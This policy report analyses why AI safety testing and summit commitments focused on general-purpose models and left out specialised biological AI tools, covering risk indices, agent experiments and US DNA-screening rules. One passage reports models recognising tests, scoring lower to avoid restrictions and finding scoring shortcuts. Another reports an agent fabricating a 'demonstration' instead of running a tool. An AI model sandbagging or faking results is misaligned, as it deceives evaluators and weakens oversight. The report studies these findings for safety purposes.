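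There is no direct evidence of lobbying over the narrow-AI clause. The published summit texts include no draft, minute or testimony in which a company asks governments to drop it. Wei and colleagues finished their interviews three months before the Seoul summit, so their interviewees could hardly have described how the final text came about. AGORA labels the commitments as a private company's proposal, but this cataloguing label doesn't establish who wrote them. The UK government said that it and South Korea had "secured" the companies' agreement, which suggests that governments took the initiative, although a government press release would use that wording anyway. Companies may well have commented on drafts, but if they did, the definition they received probably already left out narrow AI, as the British one had since September 2023, so they had no need to ask for its removal.

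Availability has more support. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, describes how policymakers who know they don't understand a technology turn to the dominant companies, which know a great deal about it but have their own interests. Access to models followed a similar pattern. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, eight of the 16 signatories had already agreed at Bletchley to give governments deeper access to future models before release. No one made a comparable offer for biological tools.

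Access can't fully explain the narrow scope, since many biological tools were already open to anyone. Skills and methods seem to have mattered more. Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI researcher at the American institute, had earlier advised the British taskforce. Many of the people qualified to run a government testing programme in 2023 had a similar background in language models, and would have had to learn a good deal of biology, or hire people who knew it, before they could judge a protein model.

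Industry may also have influenced the scope through research. Birhane and colleagues survey earlier work on how the AI industry's control of data, computing power and funding makes it hard for academics to study AI independently. Because the International AI Safety Report summarizes existing research, this control could have affected it without any company contacting its writers. But academics could have studied the risks of biological tools with relatively little help from the large AI companies, so industry control doesn't fully explain the shortage of such research in 2024. Funders and journals may also have been more interested in chatbots.

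The two kinds of influence call for different remedies. Stricter disclosure of meetings and drafts would expose a company that lobbied over a definition, but it would not help an institute whose staff know only language models. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society with funding from outside industry. For biological tools, that would mean hiring biologists, which a government could do without any company's agreement.

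## Studies that tried to assess specialised tools

A safety institute with biologists on its staff would still have needed a way to test biological tools, and its methods for testing chatbots were poorly suited to them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, made this case most fully. Its researchers thought the tools were risky enough that the UK government should act, but advised officials to assess them first using published research and expert opinion.

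### Why chatbot tests don't transfer

*Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, starts from automated tests and red teaming, two methods that the UK institute was already using on chatbots. In red teaming, people try to get harmful information out of a model. Both methods are fairly easy to repeat because all chatbots take in and produce text, so a tester can usually reuse the same questions on the next model.

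Biological tools have no such common form. They differ in design, inputs and outputs. Smith and colleagues give the example of testing whether a protein-design tool could create new toxins. The same test would be useless for a genome assembly tool, which doesn't design proteins. Most tools also require technical skills, which vary from tool to tool, so a tool may do badly in a test because it is weak or because the tester doesn't know how to use it.

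Smith and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet identify the riskiest tools, which an institute would need to do to test only those. An institute testing chatbots can start with a few well-known companies and the models that took the most compute to train, which is roughly what the UK institute did. But leading biological tools come from many universities and companies, and some took little compute to train.

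It is also unclear which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest, and so which tools would help an attacker most. The answer may depend on the attacker, since a poorly funded group might gain most from tools that save effort, and a well-funded one from tools that extend what is scientifically possible.

Finally, the tests could be dangerous. A realistic test might have the tester use the tool for a task a weapon-maker would need to do, and others could learn how to do it from a description of the test.

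In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead argues that people who red-team a chatbot mostly want to know whether it gives non-experts dangerous information that experts already have. With a biological tool, they may need to know whether it can produce dangerous information that nobody had before. Confirming that a design works could mean making it in a laboratory, which Halstead considers too risky and too expensive.

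Halstead also describes obstacles to controlling the tools. Self-regulation is easier among a few similar companies than among many research groups, some of which might move to another country to avoid strict rules. Biologists have strong norms of sharing their work, and users can easily remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. These obstacles are good reasons to expect trouble with regulation but weaker reasons not to test the tools, since openness makes testing easier.

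*AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that relying on developers to assess new biological models voluntarily won't be enough, because academics are under pressure to publish quickly, developers lack expertise in biosecurity, and there is no standard way to evaluate the risks.

### How far compute thresholds miss AlphaFold 2

Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with AlphaFold 2, which took about 3 × 10²¹ floating-point operations to train. The lowest threshold in the table is 10²³, about 33 times as many.

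| Threshold (operations) | Where it applies | Multiple of AlphaFold 2's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | The European Commission's rough test for general-purpose AI, and a 2023 US reporting rule for biological models | About 33 |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | About 3,300 |
| 10²⁶ | California's definition of a frontier model | About 33,000 |

Doubling AlphaFold 2's compute five times would still leave it just short of the lowest threshold. Reaching California's threshold would take about 15 doublings.

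AlphaFold 2 is an important tool that shows a biological model can lead its field with little compute, so a hazardous one probably could too. Nobody is suggesting that AlphaFold 2 itself is especially dangerous.

Lowering the threshold to AlphaFold 2's level would bring in many ordinary research groups, regardless of whether their models were risky. The UK institute's largest protein model used about twice AlphaFold 2's compute, at a cost of roughly $20,000. At the same prices, the lower threshold would apply to anyone who spent about $10,000 on computer time.

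The largest biological models do pass the lowest threshold. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a range of 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations for the few models with usable estimates. A model at the top of that range would exceed 10²³ tenfold and fall ten times short of 10²⁵. Epoch AI also concludes that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the supply and quality of data than on compute. If so, biological models could become more capable without coming much closer to the thresholds.

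### The Global Risk Index

CLTR's alternative was document-based risk assessment. Smith and colleagues proposed using it across many kinds of tool to find the riskiest types. If the literature and experts couldn't provide enough information about one of these types, specialists could red-team some of its models. Their findings could then inform automated tests for later models. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, the same researchers asked the government to repeat the assessment regularly and asked the UK institute to include biological tools in its safety research.

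Halstead's analysis for GovAI, written soon after the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, supported assessing the risks of biological AI tools, but he knew of no published assessment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe later produced one, the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. Its main report is dated September 2025 (*BioTIER*, 2026).

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) defines eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. The researchers found 1,131 tools, slightly more than the 1,107 reported in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, and selected 57 leading ones for detailed assessment. They considered what each tool could do that might aid misuse, how mature and available it was, how it might change, and which stage of a weapon's development it could affect, and then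 gave the tools composite scores.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they needed a case-by-case follow-up assessment. In Zakaria's version of the scale, these groups are called "recommended action" and "consider action". The remaining 29 tools, about half, needed no immediate action.

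Eight of the 13 potentially dangerous tools (the red group), or 61.5%, were fully open. One more or one fewer open tool would have changed that share by nearly eight percentage points, so it is weak evidence about biological tools in general. Some tools may also have been put in the red group partly because they were open, since the researchers considered availability when assessing them.

A related result avoids part of that problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility, meaning that developers generally did not restrict the more worrying tools more than others. With a sample of only 57 tools, the study could have missed a weak relationship.

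### What the scores can't show

A red rating means that the published evidence is worrying. The researchers did not run the tools, so the rating doesn't mean anyone has shown that a tool can help cause serious harm.

An assessor working from documents usually knows how well a tool did on the problems its developers chose, and must judge whether it would do as well on a dangerous one. The tool might do worse because the developers may have left out the relevant data, or too little of it may exist. It might also do better than its paper suggests if someone trains it further.

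Good results on a computer may not carry over to the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes four achievements: predicting what a protein does, designing one that works, producing a viable organism and producing a hazardous one. It reports that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments to confirm the result. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a summary of a report by the US National Academies, describes biological models as still limited in predicting how disease develops. Laboratory tests could measure the gap between a particular tool's results on a computer and in the laboratory, which scores based on published papers can't do.

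Assessors can also miss tools or judge them too late. Epoch AI cautions that it has little insight into the models biotechnology and drug companies build for their own use, and anyone else who relies on publications will have the same problem. Most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old at the time of the research, so a list of leading tools soon goes out of date. RAND calls existing assessments "mostly static and descriptive" and is building an observatory to update them continuously.

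Outsiders can't easily check the ratings either. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues, points out that the index doesn't name its finalists. Withholding the names is probably the right decision. Halstead had advised governments not to publish such assessments at all, because even a summary of public research can draw attention to dangerous information. But without the names, other researchers can't run a red-rated tool to see whether they agree with the rating.

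The most serious limitation is that assessors can review the literature on a tool only once that literature exists, and by then many developers have released the tool. As Zakaria notes, nobody can recall an open tool after its release. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues for evaluating models before deployment, starting with the capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic. Testers could then set priorities without relying on compute, but they would still need to know which models have those capabilities.

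The two approaches are compatible, because CLTR never ruled out evaluation, but the order in which an institute uses them matters. If it always began with documents, it would learn about most open tools too late to influence their release. If it insisted on testing every tool before release, it would need hundreds of laboratories to cooperate.

The National Academies proposed another way to keep track of tools, by watching for observable signs of new capabilities. *From capability uplift to capability governance* (Luhachack, Connell and Berger, 2026) describes this as an "if–then" approach. It could save a government from assessing every tool in equal depth, as long as someone is responsible for watching.

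### How many tools have safeguards

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* reports that only 3% of 375 tools had safeguards. This figure appears to come from Epoch AI's earlier database, which *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes as covering "over 360 models", fewer than 3% of them with safeguards. By either count, about 11 tools at most had safeguards.

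Villalobos and Atanasov defined safeguards broadly, to include filtering dangerous data out of training, refusing certain requests, restricting access and evaluating a model's risks. Evaluation alone doesn't protect anyone, so the number of models with actual barriers to misuse may have been smaller still. But many of the models without safeguards may not have needed them. The most capable models, including ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tended to have more safeguards.

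Epoch AI's later survey found safeguards on 3.2% of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Over half of the models with safeguards were leading language models, which Epoch AI had included because they are useful in biology. Among the other models, about 17 (1.4%) had safeguards.

The later survey also counted risk assessments and evaluations separately from safeguards. Developers reported a risk assessment for 2.5% of the models and an evaluation, meaning a test of whether the model could do something relevant to a biological risk, for 2.3%. Language models accounted for 68% of those evaluations, so developers reported one for only about nine other models.

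These numbers are approximate. Epoch AI used a language model to extract most of the information from papers. Its staff checked every entry that reported safeguards but fully reviewed only 72 models by hand. Some developers may have tested their models without saying so. Even if the true number of reported evaluations were several times higher, nearly all biological models would have been released without one.

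### Direct tests of biological models

A few research groups have tested biological models, mostly in 2025 and 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reviews several tests of the DNA model Evo 2, whose developers had left the genomes of viruses known to infect people out of its training data. In one study, researchers restored some of the missing information through further training and then tested the model on a prediction task involving a human virus. The retrained model had modest success, so leaving out the genomes had not permanently removed the ability.

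Another group used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria but not people, and made the designs in a laboratory. Sixteen of the resulting viruses were viable, and some were quite different from known ones. The researchers wanted to learn what the models could design rather than evaluate their safety in the usual sense, but the study provided laboratory evidence that a document-based assessment lacks.

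Later studies found limits to what Evo 2 can do. Black and colleagues, whose study the review also describes, showed that it could produce viable viruses of this kind only when the designs stayed close to known sequences. This didn't entirely reassure them, because a design can be dangerous without being very original. Other researchers compared DNA generated by Evo 2 to natural DNA, which can be done without a laboratory and without creating an organism. They found that the model reproduced some features poorly, including the way genomes are organised over long distances.

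The UK institute's October 2026 study of filtered training data belongs with these. Like the first Evo 2 study, it mainly tested a safeguard.

Between them, these studies tested a model after further training, made harmless organisms from its designs, compared its output with nature, and varied its training data. None is a complete test of whether a tool would help someone make a weapon, and most of the Evo 2 results are weak evidence about tools that do something else. But researchers learned useful things about dangerous capabilities without creating a dangerous pathogen.

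Stand-ins work partly because many biological skills can be used for good or harm. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* makes this point about protein models, whose ability to design treatments can also be a cause for concern. Performance on a harmless task is therefore some evidence about performance on a harmful one, but it is imperfect, especially if the developers removed harmful data from training, as they did with Evo 2.

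### Were the tools too difficult to assess?

The clearest support for the difficulty explanation comes from a Chinese study of general-purpose models, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applies a framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The study acknowledges that biological foundation models could significantly affect what an attacker can do, but leaves them out "due to the absence of standardized benchmarks".

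Benchmarks for biological AI models are missing partly because few people have worked on them. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, contrasts the lack of basic measurements for these models with the growing set of tests for general-purpose AI. SecureBio alone has developed three of these tests, including *BioTIER*. Researchers made them because they wanted to study chatbots, and they might have made some for protein models too, though probably at greater expense.

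There is also no published case of a safety institute starting to evaluate biological tools and then giving up. One would expect such cases if difficulty had been the main obstacle. CLTR and GovAI predicted that evaluation would be impractical, which may have discouraged people from trying, but they recommended another method instead. The Global Risk Index shows that this method was feasible by 2025. A government institute could have done the same work, so difficulty doesn't explain why none published such an assessment.

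The UK institute may have done some of this work privately. Halstead reported in 2024 that the institute was supporting work on the risks of biological tools but had not yet published much about it. If the institute followed GovAI's advice, it would have kept the results confidential.

Language-model evaluations have serious problems of their own. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly recognise test prompts, and that in some experiments models scored lower when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Models also find shortcuts that earn good scores without doing the task. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Researchers have designed tests to catch this behaviour, with only partial success so far, and the institutes have carried on testing. A protein model that takes in sequences rather than instructions seems much less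 likely to cause this particular problem.

It is also hard to tell from a chatbot's score what its user could do in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study in which novices using language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised study of 153 people, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists working within their own specialities scored 22.1%, but this didn't show that the model could help someone through a whole experiment.

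These results are about as far from proving that a chatbot could help someone carry out an attack as the Evo 2 studies are from proving it of a biological tool. In both cases, testers have to substitute safer tasks. Nobody concluded from the chatbot results that evaluating chatbots was pointless. An institute that rejected tests of biological tools because the tests couldn't safely include the final, dangerous step would be holding those tools to a higher standard than chatbots.

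The explanation that specialised tools were left out because they are hard to assess now rests mostly on cost. To cover eight categories of tool, an institute would need several methods and several kinds of specialist, and might use some of the tests only a few times.

About one in five models in Epoch AI's later survey is an adapted version of another model, and 58 are based on ESM-2, a family of protein models. An institute that tested the most common base models would learn something about many others, though it would have to check whether further training had added new abilities. This would still cost much less than testing a thousand tools separately.

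Specialised tools are a little harder to access than the Global Risk Index figures suggest. In Epoch AI's broader sample, 58% of models came with the code to run them, but only 23% came with trained weights. For many models without weights, a tester would have to ask the developer for help or retrain the model. The index's red group was more open, and its eight fully open tools would have been a reasonable place to start testing.

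CLTR's point that nobody knew which tools to choose was therefore strong in 2024 but weaker after September 2025, because by then its own researchers had helped draw up a list of 13.

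## Experiments with language-model agents that use biological tools

A safety institute might not need to test even 13 biological tools if it could test the language-model agents that most people would use to run them. These agents can plan a task, run programs and fix their own mistakes with little human help. Many biological tools are hard to use because a user may have to type commands, prepare data in an exact format and work out why the program has crashed. If an agent does all this, far more people can use tools that would otherwise require a specialist, and an institute can cover much of the risk from a thousand tools by testing a few leading agents.

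This argument could justify focusing on general-purpose models even to someone who worries mainly about specialised tools. The idea behind it predates the Bletchley summit. Sandbrink (2023) suggested in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models might let people operate design tools in ordinary language. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues later cited agents' use of tools as a reason to discuss specialised tools rather than omit them.

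The argument holds only if agents can operate the tools and the people most likely to cause harm need an agent's help. Several groups published experiments in 2026 on whether agents can operate the tools, but these provide much less evidence about who would need the help.

### RAND's test of seven agents

In June 2026, RAND published *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* by Lee, Worland and colleagues. The researchers built agents on four closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. They had in mind a user with a background in the life sciences but no special skill with biological software.

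The first experiment tested whether agents could choose a suitable tool. It used 61 questions, each asked both with and without a list of 53 tools to choose from. Thirty-two of the questions named only a function, such as designing a protein. With the list, six of the seven models chose a suitable tool more than 80% of the time, and all seven did slightly worse without it.

The other 29 questions described a project that carried some risk of misuse, and many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues wrote the two sets of questions separately, so the project questions may have been harder.

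The researchers then ran two case studies in which agents operated a tool whose code was already on their computer. In one, agents had to reproduce calculations from the published paper on EVEscape, the program that forecasts viral variants. In the other, they had to show that they could carry out a basic protein redesign with ESM3, a protein-design model.

Agents that attempted these tasks could generally do them, but not every time. Many failures came from one small mistake, such as a calculation error or a missing piece of data. Grok sometimes wrongly concluded that its computer wasn't powerful enough to run ESM3 and produced its own "demonstration" instead. Adding more biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help. In one ESM3 task it made the agents perform worse, possibly by distracting them from data they needed.

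GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were probably among the most capable models in the study, but the researchers learned relatively little about them because refusals or the developers' content filters stopped much of the work. This included every request that involved one of the two viruses in the EVEscape study. The open-weight models refused much less often. On the simpler ESM3 task, the best of them were about as reliable as the closed models, although Lee and colleagues warn that the task was too easy to reveal a gap in design ability between the two groups.

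Government institutes often receive models with fewer safeguards, so they are better placed than RAND to find out what the strongest agents can do with a biological tool.

### What the RAND study left out

Lee and colleagues had no human comparison group, so they couldn't say how much an agent adds to what a person could do alone. They didn't test whether agents could obtain and install a tool. They also gave each agent a single set of instructions, which they think probably led them to underestimate the risk, because a real user could notice a mistake and ask for a correction.

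Most importantly for the argument about agents, the experiments did not measure how good the tools were. The ESM3 study scored whether an agent followed a sensible procedure, not whether the resulting protein would work, and it included no laboratory experiments. This deliberately separated the agent's skill from the tool's, which is a reasonable way to study agents. But if ESM3's developers released a much better version, the agents' scores could stay the same while the risk went up.

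The study also depended on an earlier assessment of the tools. Lee and colleagues chose EVEscape and ESM3 because the Global Risk Index rated both as high priorities, and they took their list of 53 tools from the index's private version. An institute that examined only agents would not have known which tools to give the agents.

### Harder tasks and human comparisons

The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran a longer test on an earlier generation of models. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) divided a protein-design project into a planning task and eight practical steps, and gave 15 models ten attempts at each. Seven models refused every task. The researchers also recruited 11 human experts for three of the tasks, with time limits of one to four hours. The table compares the experts' average scores, out of 1, with those of the two best models.

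| Task | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the project | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Running the design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choosing the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The models did better than the experts at planning and judging results, but the experts did at least as well at running the tool. The seven experts with the most relevant experience averaged 0.94 on that task. With so few people the figure is rough, but it suggests that someone who already knows these tools doesn't need an agent to operate them.

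Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score on every practical step at least once. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating a model's chance of completing the whole project by multiplying its success rates on the steps, which gives just under 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. A person who caught its mistakes along the way could probably do much better, and newer models may too.

SecureBio found a similar pattern with *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests that includes some of the computer work for assembling viral DNA. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, leading models matched or beat biologists with PhDs on well-documented procedures. Their results were more mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity, and they could not automate the whole process.

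Agents' ability to use these tools is fairly new. Lee and colleagues cite tests that OpenAI reported for its 2024 model o1. A specially trained version of GPT-4o succeeded in 10% of attempts at a task using AlphaFold, and every other model tested, including o1, scored zero.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of computer tasks that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so testing an agent on its own may overstate what its user would achieve.

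Even an agent that runs a biological tool perfectly gives a novice only a design. The users of greatest concern would also have to work in a laboratory, where models from mid-2025 did not significantly help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports this result from a trial in which participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and the models ran without safety classifiers. Newer models might help more.

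Researchers also disagree about whether existing tests of agents measure the right thing. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) criticises recent tests, including Cai and colleagues', for failing to capture how far biological tools increase a language model's dangerous capabilities. One way to measure this would be to give an agent the same task with and without a tool. Comparing the results would show how much the tool helped the agent, which the RAND scores don't show.

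### Wider access and a higher ceiling

AI could make biological misuse worse by letting more people do what only experts can do now, or by letting experts do things nobody can do now. Biosecurity researchers call these lowering the barriers and raising the ceiling. In 2023, Sandbrink associated language models mainly with lower barriers and biological design tools mainly with a higher ceiling. He was most concerned about combining the two kinds of tool, because language models could make the new capabilities created by design tools available to more people.

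He didn't think the division was permanent. Design tools might also widen access if their designs became good enough to use without laboratory checks, and language models might become better at biological design than specialised tools. In the second case, a focus on general-purpose models would also cover the ceiling. The 2026 experiments don't show that this has happened, since the agents in the RAND and SecureBio tests still relied on specialised tools for design.

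Experts disagree about which concern is greater. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 people from universities, companies and government. Several emphasised general-purpose models, which could help a wider range of people, while others focused on specialised tools and what sophisticated groups could do with them. The summary doesn't give the number on each side. Suggestions included stricter refusals by widely used models and more rigorous oversight of the riskier design tools, and doing both would take more than testing agents.

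Sandbrink thought the worst outcomes would come from a higher ceiling of harm, but that terrorists were unlikely to cause them, because few people want to and the work would still take considerable skill, time and resources. He also worried that better design tools might make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The UK institute's early focus on novices was closer to the concerns of people worried about access.

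The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the companies that make the agents, published a short paper addressing both concerns in July 2026. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* draws on experts from member companies and elsewhere, and divides the risks into lower barriers to entry and a higher ceiling of harm. Under lower barriers, it includes agents that help people choose and run tools, or that rebuild tools to which developers have restricted access.

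The Forum treats the ceiling more narrowly than Sandbrink does. Its paper covers only the interaction between frontier AI and biological tools, so in most of its examples a frontier system finds new patterns in data, improves a design or combines several tools. The paper leaves out the case where a biological tool improves and a scientist uses it without an agent. That scope is a natural choice for a body that represents frontier developers, but it makes their models central to a problem that comes partly from the biological tools themselves.

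The Forum acknowledges that frontier developers "are not positioned to monitor the broader ecosystem of biological tools", and it recommends evaluating frontier systems and biological tools in combination. It warns about expert users as well as novices. These statements are useful evidence because the Forum's members would gain the most from saying that tests of their agents were enough.

Both trends seem to be under way. Teran (2026), commenting on a survey of recent developments in AI and biology, wrote that protein-design tools had continued to improve, while coding agents had opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. Testing agents would help governments track the spread of these skills, but governments would need to examine the design tools themselves to track how they are improving.

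### How much agent testing can cover

The argument works best for the user Lee and colleagues had in mind, who knows some biology but can't operate the software. This person probably can't run a tool that leading agents can't run. If the agents can run it, their developer may be able to add refusals or monitor how people use them. The argument also applies to complete novices, although they would still have to do the laboratory work.

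Tests of agents are poorly suited to expert users, because a trained scientist who downloads an open tool and runs it directly would never encounter an agent's refusals or monitoring. The tests are still relevant, since agents could save experts time, but they don't cover what experts can already do without an agent.

The argument also does not explain the narrowing in 2024 well. When companies at the Seoul summit and the interim International AI Safety Report adopted general-purpose definitions that May, agents could not yet operate biological tools reliably. People could have foreseen that agents would learn to do so, as Sandbrink did. But the British organisers of the Bletchley summit had treated the possibility that general AI would use narrow AI as a reason to consider both.

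The argument also does not justify most of the biology testing that the safety institutes have published, because it supports giving an agent a biological tool and seeing what it can do, not asking a chatbot questions about microbiology. The institutes' joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet included biology tasks, and the UK institute later studied whether agents could rebuild tools, but little else of this kind is public. RAND and SecureBio both ran their tests in Inspect, the UK institute's own software, so the institute already had a suitable system.

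The evidence justifies putting agents first, especially since 2026, and spending less on separate tests of tools that matter mainly because novices might gain access to them. This could explain much of the attention to general-purpose models, but not the decision to leave out specialised tools. An institute could spend most of its budget on agents and still test a few of the most worrying tools directly, and the companies at Seoul could have kept the clause on narrow AI without testing agents any less.

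## Where governments and researchers did cover specialised tools

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that included a reporting rule for general-purpose models and set a stricter threshold for biological models. The commitments that companies made at Seoul six months later covered only general-purpose models.

That rule was one of four American measures on biological tools or the DNA people might use to carry out the tools' designs.

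| Measure | What it required | Whether it took effect | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule (October 2023) | Companies had to report on large biological models | Unclear whether any developer of a biological model reported | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| DNA-screening framework (April 2024) | Federally funded researchers had to buy DNA from providers that screen orders | Providers' duties began in April 2025 | Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 |
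| Request for information (October 2024) | Nothing, since it only invited advice | Comments closed in December 2024 | The institute has published no test of a biological model since |
| National screening policy (November 2026) | Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers | Full force in October 2027 | Current policy |

### The lower threshold for biological models

Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report on powerful models they were training or planning to train. The requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). The largest biological models would have exceeded that lower threshold, though AlphaFold 2 would have fallen well below it.

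Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons, but the order did not require them to run such tests. Since few developers of biological models report any evaluation, the government would mostly have learned that a model existed and who had it. Even so, a list of large biological models would have given a starting point to an institute that didn't know which tools to examine.

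The rule also had a gap, because only "companies" had to report on models. A neighbouring requirement to report large computing clusters covered individuals and other organisations too. On a plain reading, a university that trained a large biological model did not have to report it.

Commerce could replace these provisional thresholds, and in September 2024 it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, gives the threshold for models as 10²⁶ operations, but leaves unclear what threshold Commerce intended for biological models.

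Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The lower threshold had existed for less than 15 months. Trump revoked the whole order at once, so the revocation is poor evidence of what his officials thought about biological models.

Some of the order's other work lasted longer. Biden had told the Defense Department to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies that would cover the risks of "generative AI models trained on biological data". The Academies' 2025 report on AI in the life sciences fits that description. Federal agencies also had to review whether the data they released could help someone train a model for weapons work, a way to control specialised tools without testing them.

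### A request for advice on chemical and biological models

In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute asked the public how developers could build and use "chem-bio" models responsibly. The institute's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (NIST, 2024) defined these as models that can help analyse, predict or generate new chemical or biological sequences, structures or functions. Its examples included protein-design software, genome assembly tools and automated laboratories.

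The definition had no compute threshold and did not require a tool to be versatile. It would cover every version of AlphaFold, as well as a program that only predicts toxicity, which the International AI Safety Report's scope excludes. For these two sciences, the definition was wider than the Bletchley clause because a tool did not have to match "today's most advanced models" to count.

The institute's questions show that it understood the technical problems. It asked whether testers could adapt benchmarks and red teaming to models with specialised designs, and how far one test could work for several types of model. CLTR had raised similar difficulties. The institute also asked about language models that operate biological tools, and about what safety institutes in particular could contribute. It asked these questions two years before its British counterpart published any study of biological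 tools.

Several organisations replied, including the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024). The leading AI companies replied through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2024), which welcomed the request and explained that its own work focused on "advanced general-purpose AI". Nothing in this public letter indicates that the companies wanted the institute to leave biological tools alone, though such a letter wouldn't reveal private lobbying.

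The institute had said only that the answers "may inform" its approach. Comments closed on 3 December 2024, seven weeks before the change of president. Revoking Biden's order therefore did not cancel the request, and the institute could still have acted on the replies under its new name, CAISI. It may have done so privately, but publicly it has tested language models. Steph Guerra, the contact named in the notice, has since left.

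### American policy on AI and biology since 2025

Trump signed his own order on advanced AI in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sets up a voluntary review in which companies may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials will use classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".

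A protein model could hardly qualify under the order, however hazardous its designs, because it can't break into a computer network. Even a chatbot with alarming biological skills would qualify only if it was also good at hacking. The order is narrower in this respect than the Seoul commitments, which covered every severe risk from a frontier model. CAISI's separate assignment under the administration's AI plan includes biological risks, but only those from frontier systems.

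The administration has done more about laboratory research. In July 2026 it banned federal funding for certain experiments that could make biological agents more dangerous, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. The ban replaced the 2024 policy that the AI Safety Institute had cited to explain what dual-use research meant. It applies to research "involving a biological agent" that could lead to listed outcomes, such as resistance to treatment. It is unclear whether training a model on data about such an agent could count, but the definition seems to have been written for experiments.

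### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A design on a computer can't infect anyone until someone turns it into a molecule, and many laboratories do this by ordering DNA from a company. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains how these companies screen orders. They compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fill, delay or refuse the order.

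Biden's 2023 executive order made DNA synthesis screening part of AI policy. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented it as a "targeted measure" against the misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. Researchers with federal life-sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from providers that followed the framework. Providers' duties began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*.

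Nine days later, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to an official notice on ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came 15 months late. Providers had reason to be confused in the meantime. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) pointed out on 2 October that they had 11 days before they would have to judge sequences by what they do rather than by resemblance to a government list, although the promised guidance had not appeared.

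The new US DNA screening policy, issued on 5 November 2026, is stricter than the old one. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, suppliers to federally funded researchers must use NIST-verified screening systems, check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test the screening by trying to get dangerous orders past it, whereas the earlier system relied on suppliers' assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

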